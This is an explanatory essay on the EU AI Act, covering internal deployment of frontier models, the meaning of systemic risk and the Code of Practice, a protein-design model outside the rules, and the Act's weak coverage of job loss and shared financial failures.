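A company may train a model more capable than anything on sale and use it only in its own laboratory to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. Researchers call this internal deployment. It may be temporary. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. An internally deployed model could contribute to a loss of human control before anyone outside the company had used it.

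California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, so whether it covers internal deployment depends on how several of its definitions are read together. Christoph Winter, who edits the legal commentary Pistillo wrote for, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions on frontier AI can reasonably be read in more than one way.

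The best argument that the Act applies starts from the fact that companies usually build a model into a system, such as a coding agent with access to their software and computers. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. Recital 97 says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for general-purpose models would then apply.

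The last step matters because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to models rather than systems. Even if the Act covered the assistant, the company would have almost nothing to do, because an assistant for AI researchers is not on the high-risk list.

Pistillo also considers the more direct argument that "placing on the market" includes using a model in the provider's own business. Some other EU laws support this reading, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

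There are several arguments on the other side:

- Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who put AI systems into service, but mentions general-purpose models only when providers place them on the market. The legislators could have treated the two alike and did not.
- The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.
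- The link between putting a system into service and placing its model on the market appears only in a recital, which cannot override an article.

Under Recital 97, the duties for models also should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that organizes the company's archives would qualify, but one that writes most of the code for its next product probably would not. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which suggests that the exception was not meant for the most powerful models. However, a company could argue that no obligation is "relevant" until it places the model on the market.

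The Commission's guidelines support covering some internal use of models. They list such use as an example of placing a model on the market if the company could not deliver a product or service to others without it, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The law firm Clifford Chance considers what they clarify about internal use to be helpful but not sufficient (*GPAI Guidelines Insights*, 2025).

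The research exclusions would probably not exempt the company. A model that also drafts contracts and fixes software does not have science as its sole purpose, and research meant to improve a commercial model looks product-oriented. Article 2(8) exempts the work of building a model before its first use. Pistillo reads that exemption as ending once staff start using the finished model as a tool. The company could still argue that using the finished model to build a new one counts as developing the new one.

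Where staff use the coding agent may matter more than any of these arguments. If engineers in the company's Paris office use it, the company has supplied it for its own use in the EU, and the case for coverage is fairly strong. If only staff in California can use it, the case is much weaker. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, such as when the Californian staff send research results to Paris, but it does not mention models. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by keeping its strongest model away from its European staff, though this would do very little to make the model safer.

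### Duties before release

If a company plans to release a model in the EU, some of its duties begin long before the release. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which the model acquires its general abilities. Later versions from the same provider count as the same model. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life.

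The company should also estimate before training begins how much computing power it will need. Suppose it decides on 1 March to train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training lasts until summer and the release is planned for autumn.

The Code of Practice is more detailed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows that signatories commit to deciding whether to go ahead with a model's development, release or use based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* says that each company's safety framework should cover models still in development, and that a full risk assessment should be complete before release. Pistillo says signatories must also report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate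 other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. A company that never intends to release its model could sign the Code and still argue that the Act does not cover that model.

These early duties are also hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release. One possible answer is that they apply only because the company is going to release the model and will then have to show that it managed the risks from the start. On that view, the Commission would have trouble enforcing them against a company that abandons its model after training or has not decided whether to release it. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) observes that the AI Office was supposed to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant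 explanation. The Commission has nevertheless been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

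## What does "systemic risk" add for the most capable models?

The tests described so far mostly cover only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are broader because they depend on "systemic risk", which the Act defines to include harm to "the society as a whole". No other duty that the Act places on companies covers such a wide range of harm. How much this adds depends on which models the rules apply to and how their providers interpret a very open definition.

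### The definition, part by part

The definition in Article 3(65), shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, sets three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
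- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's provider through the companies that build products on it.

Help with building a biological weapon meets all three conditions. An older model might repeat a textbook's explanation of viruses, but a leading model might also work out why a beginner's experiment failed, so the danger grows with capability. An epidemic would disrupt the whole EU market, and any app built on the model could offer the same help unless someone blocked it. By contrast, a translation app that leaks a customer's letters breaches that customer's rights, but the leak doesn't depend on advanced capabilities or spread any further. Data protection law deals with it instead.

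Recital 110 helps to interpret the definition. The list on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page is long and open-ended. It starts with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety. It continues with harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and with the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Then come the risks that "international approaches" to AI have picked out:

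- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to making weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- models that use tools, control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and breaches of privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights;
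- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

This list does not fit the definition perfectly. The legislators plainly regarded bias as a systemic risk, but it is hard to see how bias could be specific to today's most advanced models, since models were biased long before these existed. The list includes economic security but not unemployment, the environment or the concentration of power.

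### Which models count

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the AI Omnibus did not change this threshold.

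A common rule of thumb for language models gives a rough estimate:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over 10^25? |
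| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. But the law counts cumulative compute, and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in that count. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could therefore cross the threshold without making the model larger, by using another 3.7 × 10^24 operations for this work.

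A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the larger model in the table, that would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than most companies use for fine-tuning. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations instead, according to the law firm Freshfields.

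A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

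Carey thinks the threshold gives providers little guidance because it identifies no particular danger and wrongly implies that risk grows in proportion to training compute. A developer can improve a model's results by giving it more computing time when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. A small model inside critical infrastructure could also do more harm than a very large one that few people use. By Carey's count, about 25 models had passed 10^25 operations in 2025.

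These are good objections to using compute as a measure of risk, but the threshold mainly decides who has to carry out an assessment. A company can estimate its compute before training begins, which it cannot do for most capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act and can individually designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Designation is the harder problem, because it takes time and expertise and someone has to notice the model first.

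### What providers must do, and what the Commission can demand

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties in addition to the documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models. They must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level from its development, release or use;
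- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The wide definition matters for the second duty. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while the provider of a leading language model must also consider risks to public security and society as a whole.

The Commission's powers under Article 93 follow the same definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article's only stated condition for these stronger measures is that they be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would expect good reasons.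 The AI Office can start a structured dialogue before any request, and if the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request. A provider can recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, but it cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

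### From a list of risks to a release decision

Article 55 does not specify how a company should assess a systemic risk. The main guidance is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted. Signatories commit to a full assessment before release and lighter checks throughout a model's life.

Suppose a company wants to release a new language model and is assessing whether the model could help people make biological weapons. The company must always include this risk, so identifying it is easy. It writes scenarios, such as one in which a person without laboratory training uses the model to grow a dangerous virus.

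To analyse the risk, the company reviews the scientific literature, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. One possible test is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. For example, 100 volunteers might each plan how to grow a harmless virus. Of the 50 who can only search the web, 10 might write a workable plan, compared with 14 of the 50 who can also use the model.

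The company must have decided in advance what result it would accept. The European Commission's text calls for measurable "tiers" of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Our imaginary company has set a tier at double the success rate of web search, or 20 plans. With groups this small, the result could vary by a few plans through chance, and the testers may not have brought out the model's full capabilities. The Code therefore requires a safety margin, and the company has decided to treat the model as having reached the tier at 15 plans.

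On this evidence, 14 plans would be acceptable. But when the testers repeat the study with better prompts and more tools, the volunteers with the model write 17. The company must reduce the risk before going ahead. It could filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, block dangerous answers or limit access to vetted users. Then it assesses the risk again. If the count falls to 11 and the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them, the company can release the model.

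The company sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision, along with the framework describing its general method. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considered this process much more rigorous than companies' practice at the time, but pointed out its main weakness, that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. Setting the risk tiers in advance at least makes it harder for companies to change them just before a profitable release.

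### Four fixed risks and a list of examples

The Code treats other risks differently from biological weapons. Appendix 1.1 covers five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists examples that signatories draw on when they look for risks. Appendix 1.4 names four "specified" risks that signatories must always assess. The table shows where some of the main worries about AI appear.

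| Risk | Named in Recital 110 | Example in Appendix 1.1 | Always assessed under Appendix 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Partly, as disinformation | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
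| Economic security | Yes | Yes | No |
| Damage to the environment | No | Yes | No |
| Concentration of power | No | Yes | No |

Other examples in Appendix 1.1 include public mental health, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and the welfare of non-human beings. The list is broad for an EU technology law, but being on it has limited consequences.

Suppose the company with the new language model puts economic security on its initial list of risks, and then asks whether the risk meets the three conditions in the Act's definition. It could conclude that older models threaten economic security just as much, and drop the risk. It would still have to describe to the AI Office how it identified risks, but it would not have to run any tests for this one. If it kept the risk, it could use acceptance criteria other than measurable tiers where tiers were unsuitable.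 The Code does not allow that flexibility for the four specified risks.

A determined regulator could still use the examples. The AI Office could, for instance, ask why a company's report dismissed economic security in one sentence, and under the European Commission's text, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But a company with a limited safety budget will probably spend it on the four risks it must address.

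### How discrimination lost its place

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed more compulsory risks than the final text. Besides early versions of the final four, it included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was no longer compulsory. According to Carey, the drafters moved risks to fundamental rights into a section on "other types of risk for potential consideration". The final text restored fundamental rights as one of the five broad types of risk, but did not make discrimination a specified risk again. It still includes automated AI research, as part of loss of control and as a possible source of risk.

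Carey attributes the change to letting AI companies help define the risks they must manage. They know the most about the technology, so the list tends to shrink to what engineers can measure. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a dispute between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention for harms already affecting vulnerable groups. Covering these existing harms would have made companies' costs harder to predict. Hacker and colleagues regard the final text as a compromise with a significant gap, since manipulation is the only specified risk with much connection to fundamental rights.

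The Code says that its four risks take account of international approaches, as the Act requires. That does not explain why discrimination is left out, because Recital 110 lists bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. A better defence is that other laws already address discrimination and the Act's high-risk rules will cover AI that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, whereas hardly any other EU law deals with a model that resists human control. However, the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 and do not cover most everyday uses of a chatbot.

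### Who signed, and what they assess

The list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had already announced that it would not sign, as CSET reported. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

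The safety frameworks that companies published in 2025 focused mainly on the four specified risks. OpenAI's April framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Neither had a threshold for economic security, the environment or the concentration of power.

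Companies may assess more in the documents they send to the AI Office, but the public is unlikely to find out. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit because it prevents outsiders from checking the companies' work.

### Specific to the most advanced models

A company that wants to leave out a risk can also rely on the words "specific to". Hacker and colleagues identify three possible readings, with very different results.

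| What the definition requires | Help with biological weapons | Discrimination | False information ("hallucinations") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the most advanced models pose this category of risk | Probably excluded, because older models can help a little | Excluded | Excluded |
| The risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models | Included, if they help much more | Disputed | Doubtful |
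| The risk comes from a capability that advanced models have, even if others have it too | Included | Included | Included |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad definition but conclude that the second reading fits the law best. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, so it makes sense to compare levels of risk. Recital 110 also describes systemic risk as increasing with capability. Under the third reading, ordinary text generation would be a high-impact capability, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold based on the most advanced models.

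On the second reading, a risk can be very high and still not count if older models are about as dangerous. Hacker and colleagues argue that discrimination qualifies. The evidence on model size is mixed, but some studies find that implicit bias increases with size, and people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more. Hallucinations are a weaker case because newer models generally make fewer mistakes. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the hallucination rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4.

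A model with a lower error rate can still do more harm if more people use it. An older model that seriously misleads 4 in 1,000 of its 10 million users would affect 40,000 people, while a newer model that seriously misleads 2 in 1,000 of its 100 million users would affect 200,000. Recital 110 supports counting a model's reach, but a provider could reply that the extra harm comes from the model's popularity and is not specific to its capabilities.

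The news assistant from the earlier example, which makes 30 million voters slightly less likely to vote, would probably not count as a systemic risk either. The Code's manipulation risk concerns "strategic distortion" of people's beliefs or behaviour, and the assistant's effect on voters is not strategic. The model's provider ought to consider risks to democratic processes, which Appendix 1.1 gives as an example. But even if the assistant runs on one of the most advanced models, the provider could reasonably decide that the risk is not specific to that model, because a much older one could leave out dull stories just as well.

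The same condition becomes harder to meet as better models appear. Last year's leading model may no longer match the most advanced ones, even though it is just as dangerous as before and may have more users. Hacker and colleagues also point to older image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women. Legislators dealt with those pictures through a new ban in the AI Omnibus.

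### Does the harm have to be economic?

The definition also requires a "significant impact on the Union market". A narrow reading would require economic damage, which would fit the Act's basis in internal-market law. Discrimination might pass this test, because a biased hiring tool stops employers from finding the best workers and biased credit scoring keeps people from borrowing. A gradual loss of trust in elections would be harder to describe as economic damage.

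Hacker and colleagues prefer to see the EU market as a space that law creates and limits, with fundamental rights among its rules, so damage to those rights would count as an impact on the market. The definition gives this reading some support because it mentions an impact on the market "due to" harm to fundamental rights or society. But they admit that the definition still seems to require a separate market impact, and they would remove that requirement altogether. In the meantime, they want guidelines or a new recital to confirm that the impact need not be purely economic.

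### The Digital Services Act as an alternative

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also uses the term "systemic risk", and Hacker and colleagues think it does so better. It has no general definition. Article 34 instead requires very large platforms and search engines to assess four groups of risk:

- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
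- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical or mental wellbeing.

Under the DSA, a platform cannot escape its obligations by showing that older platforms cause the same harm, and nobody has to prove an effect on the market. The DSA rests on the same internal-market article of the EU treaties as the AI Act, so the difference in wording was a political choice that the legal basis did not require.

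The two laws also address different kinds of spread. The AI Act deals with flaws that pass from a model into the products companies build on it, while the DSA deals with harm that spreads among a service's users. An AI chatbot with a huge audience raises both problems.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the first chatbot in this class. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, against a threshold of 45 million, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) by the law firm Slaughter and May. It will then have to assess every year how ChatGPT affects elections, fundamental rights and mental wellbeing, all of which the Code's safety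 chapter leaves to a company's judgement.

The DSA is still only a partial substitute. It applies to ChatGPT as a service, so it does not cover a smaller company's app that runs on the same OpenAI model. None of its four risk groups mentions job losses or the concentration of power.

The overlap could weaken the AI Act. When a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, Recital 118 presumes that the DSA assessment also fulfils the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Help with biological weapons may well be such a risk. For other risks, Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. A model's occasional false claim about a candidate, for example, can do more harm when a search engine shows it to millions of people in the week before an election.

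### A biology model outside the category

A model can also fall outside the systemic-risk rules because it is not "general-purpose". EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for vaccines and medicines, but might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 could plausibly make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier.

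The Act is ambiguous about whether such models count as general-purpose. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all of them concern proteins. But Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input for the Commission to consider when it designates a model.

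The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, a general-purpose model should normally have been trained with more than 10^23 operations and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates none of these, and the guidelines exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems. On that reading, ESM3's provider has no duty under the Act to assess whether the model could help with a biological weapon, because only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk.

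Compute may be a bigger obstacle than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 training operations to the smallest version, which anyone can download. But that version has 1.4 billion parameters, and with the 771 billion tokens they report, the rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well below 10^23. Their figure is a much better fit for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's servers, with safety filters. The downloadable version may therefore fail both of the guidelines' tests.

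Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 now, or revise its guidelines to cover models that are general within one scientific field. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls or its planned Biotech Act. Qureshi and colleagues prefer to combine designation with revised guidelines, which would avoid a long legislative process.

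How urgent this is depends on an open scientific question. Qureshi and colleagues cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real risk, because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Qureshi and colleagues' own ratings are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, and they did not test them in experiments. This uncertainty is a reason to be careful about restricting the model, but it is a weaker argument against requiring an assessment, which is how a provider would find out whether the danger is real.

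### Reasons to keep the category narrow

Covering more risks and more models would mean more work for companies and for the AI Office. A start-up with a small model would struggle to pay for the studies, security and reporting that Article 55 can involve. The AI Office has limited staff, who might achieve more by examining a few leading models closely than by reading hundreds of thin reports. Hacker and colleagues accept these as legitimate reasons to limit the duties, and add that a clear threshold makes the law easier to follow.

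There is also a democratic argument for keeping the list of compulsory risks short. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help people make nerve gas, so the company mainly has to answer a technical question. But people disagree about how much economic disruption or concentration of power is acceptable. If the Code made these risks compulsory, OpenAI or Google would have to set a tier for each and decide when society had reached it. Many people who want more attention to these risks would not want those companies to decide this. The AI Office could set the limits instead, but it would need a much clearer mandate than the phrase "society as a whole".

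The Act combines the question of what counts as a systemic risk with the question of which providers have to manage it. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the two. The definition could then include serious risks from models of any size, while a threshold based on compute, capability or company size would limit which providers had to manage them. The Commission could no longer treat a risk as unimportant merely because an older model also poses it. But unless the threshold also changed, the provider of that older model would have no new duty to reduce the risk.

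## Does the Act deal with job loss and economic disruption?

AI can hurt people economically in at least three ways. An employer's software can treat workers or job applicants unfairly. Automation can remove jobs or push down wages, even if every system works perfectly. AI can also fail in many firms at once, for example when banks that rely on the same model all misjudge the same kind of loan. The AI Act has detailed rules on unfair treatment at work but very little on automation or wider economic shocks. Recital 110 and the Code of Practice refer to economic security, but these references do not oblige any provider to test for such risks.

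### Hiring, managing and firing

Annex III lists two groups of AI systems for work. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. Point 4(b) covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination, that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate performance. According to *Recital 57* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the legislators included these groups because such systems can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers.

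The European Commission's *Employment* page goes through more than 30 examples, including these:

| What the tool does | High-risk? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks applicants and proposes a top five | Yes | Recruiters rely on the ranking, even if they can override it |
| Targets job adverts at selected social media users | Yes | It affects who finds out about the job |
| Gives the best shifts to the workers with the best ratings | Yes | It allocates tasks by individual behaviour |
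| Suspends a self-employed tutor's account when ratings fall | Yes | It ends the working relationship in practice |
| Schedules job interviews | No, because of the filter | This is a narrow procedural task |
| Improves the wording of a finished promotion report | No, because of the filter | The manager has already decided |
| Helps a candidate tailor a CV | No | The candidate controls it, not the employer |
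| Tells couriers where demand will be high | No | Couriers can ignore the advice without any penalty |

All the high-risk examples involve a decision about particular people. The 2021 proposal covered task allocation in general, as the wording in Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) shows. Negotiators narrowed the entry in the final text to task allocation linked to individual behaviour or traits. A warehouse system that sets the same punishing pace for everyone may therefore fall outside the list, unless it also tracks each worker's performance.

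From December 2027, Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system on them (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 26.7*). It does not require employers to consult them or get their agreement. Recital 92 describes the duty as "ancillary" to the protection of fundamental rights and says that it leaves workers' existing rights intact (copy on the website of DATUREX, a data protection firm).

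The doctoral researcher Zahra Yusifli argues that a law modelled on product safety cannot do much about the unequal power of employers and workers. Under Article 26(7), for example, a warehouse worker must be told that software will score their speed, but the Act gives them no say in what speed counts as good.

Many workers may not get even this information. The transitional exemption for older systems also covers the employers who use them, because the amended Article 111 refers to "operators". In a survey by the employment law firm Littler (2026), 94% of nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders in Europe said their organisations already used AI in HR or employment law. Not all of those tools would be high-risk, and most software changes often, but under the Act an employer with an old, stable system might never have to tell its staff about it.

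### A ranking tool and 200 replaced workers

Suppose an online furniture retailer has 1,000 employees at one site, 400 of them in customer service. In 2028 it buys AI agents, which are programs that can read customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds without help. It plans to cut 200 customer service jobs and hire ten people to supervise the agents. 200 people apply for those ten jobs, and the company uses a new AI tool to rank them.

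The ranking tool is high-risk, so its maker has the same duties as the maker of the exam-marking tool, including checking for bias and designing the tool so that people can oversee it. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool shortlists 15 men and 5 women, the person overseeing it should look into the gap. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants' qualifications may differ.

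The retailer must also tell applicants that it is using the tool, and under Article 86 a rejected applicant can ask what role the tool played and the main reasons for the decision. As a private company that provides no public service, the retailer does not need to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that the retailer's other duties would still apply if it ran the tool from an office in New York, because the tool assesses candidates in the EU.

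The agents are not on the Annex III list because they make decisions about refunds, not workers. The Act's lighter duties still apply, such as telling customers that they are dealing with AI, but neither the retailer nor the companies that provide the agents and their model have to estimate how many people will lose their jobs. Article 26(7) does not apply either, so the Act does not require the retailer to tell its staff about the agents that will replace them, although it would require the retailer to tell them about a tool that scores their phone calls.

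A trade union might point out that the European Commission interprets "termination" in Annex III broadly, to include any decision that deprives workers of continued engagement. But the retailer's managers, not the agents, decide to dismiss workers, because the agents have made it profitable. If the managers used AI to choose which 200 of the 400 employees to dismiss, that software would be high-risk.

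The union could also ask an authority to act under Article 79, but the authority would have to find a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Charter protects workers against unjustified dismissal and gives them a right to information and consultation, but neither right guarantees a job that the employer no longer needs. The union has a better argument on health, because unemployment often harms it. But an authority that accepted this argument would have to treat nearly all labour-saving software as dangerous.

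### When many banks make the same mistake

The Act's method is even less suited to failures that many companies share. Suppose ten banks each use a credit-scoring model that has a 2% chance in any year of badly underestimating how many borrowers will default. If the models fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.02^10, or about 1 in 10^17. If all ten banks use the same model, the chance is 2%, or one in 50. An average of 0.2 banks a year make the mistake in both cases, and an assessment of any single bank's system would look the same, so it would miss the danger to the economy, which comes from the models failing together.

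Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, but Article 9 only requires its provider to look for risks such as discrimination against borrowers, not financial instability. Share-trading software is not on the list, and the entry on critical infrastructure does not cover banks.

Financial law fills part of the gap. EU rules from 2014 require firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls, and require exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to assess whether they depend too heavily on a few technology suppliers, and EU supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly. This law is better suited to a supplier's service failing than to its model continuing to run but producing the same errors at every bank. The AI Act makes financial supervisors responsible for the high-risk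 AI that banks use, so the supervisors may be the first to notice such a problem, but they would probably have to rely on banking law to address it.

### What is happening to jobs

In Europe, the clearest signs of AI's effect on employment are in recruitment. Coface, a French credit insurer, and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs track vacancies that employers register with France's public employment service. They compare occupations in the same sector that differ in their exposure to AI, starting in the third quarter of 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT. By the third quarter of 2026, every additional 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). The figure was 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden.

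Before ChatGPT, exposure to AI had no statistically significant relationship with vacancies. A gap appeared in the third quarter of 2023 and has widened since. In sales, accounting, HR, IT, law and several other fields, French vacancies are now 20% to 35% lower than trends in their sectors would predict, a shortfall of more than 100,000 a year. The gap is similar for jobs that require more than four years' experience (16%) and less than one (14%), so the effect does not seem limited to beginners.

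The researchers say their results do not isolate the effect of AI. Comparing occupations within a sector accounts for shocks that hit the whole sector, but not those that hit particular occupations. For example, technology companies hired unusually many programmers in 2021 and 2022, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal. Fewer vacancies also do not necessarily mean that people lost their jobs.

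Total employment in the EU has kept growing. Social Mag's *Emploi : pourquoi l'Europe veut accélérer les reconversions*, citing the Commission's draft employment report of November 2026, puts the increase between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 at 442,000 people, or 0.2%. The employment rate for people aged 20 to 64 reached a record 76.4% in the second quarter, according to Adevărul's *România, mult sub media UE la ocuparea forței de muncă*. The Commission found slower employment growth among people aged 20 to 29 in sectors that use a lot of AI, but no conclusive evidence of net job losses, either overall or in entry-level jobs. It also estimated that the EU could have created about 440,000 more jobs in 2026 without the current problems in energy markets. Economic effects of that size could easily hide AI's effect on total employment, or be mistaken for it.

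Employers report a bigger change. In the Littler survey, which ran in August and September 2026, 28% of respondents said their organisations had cut staff because of actual or anticipated use of AI, up from 13% a year earlier. The survey is weak evidence of how many jobs were lost, because an organisation that cut five jobs counts as much as one that cut 5,000. Some employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

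The European Training Foundation, an EU agency, expects AI to significantly change the tasks in 40% to 60% of jobs but to fully automate only a small share of jobs, according to DevelopmentAid's *Artificial intelligence and labour markets*. Whether that share stays small depends on how good AI agents become, and they have been improving quickly.

Aurélien Duthoit, a Coface economist who worked on the vacancy study, suggests that companies may be adjusting quietly, by postponing recruitment or not replacing people who leave. Most legal protection against job loss begins with a dismissal, so it would not apply in these cases.

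### What labour law adds

The furniture retailer would face more obligations under labour law than under the AI Act. A 1998 EU directive on collective redundancies applies when an employer with at least 300 workers at a site plans to dismiss 30 or more of them within 30 days. The employer must consult the workers' representatives and try to agree with them on how to avoid or reduce the dismissals and soften their effects, but it can go ahead if the talks fail. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after that. These rules apply whatever the reason for the dismissals, whether the company is replacing workers with AI agents or moving the work to a cheaper country.

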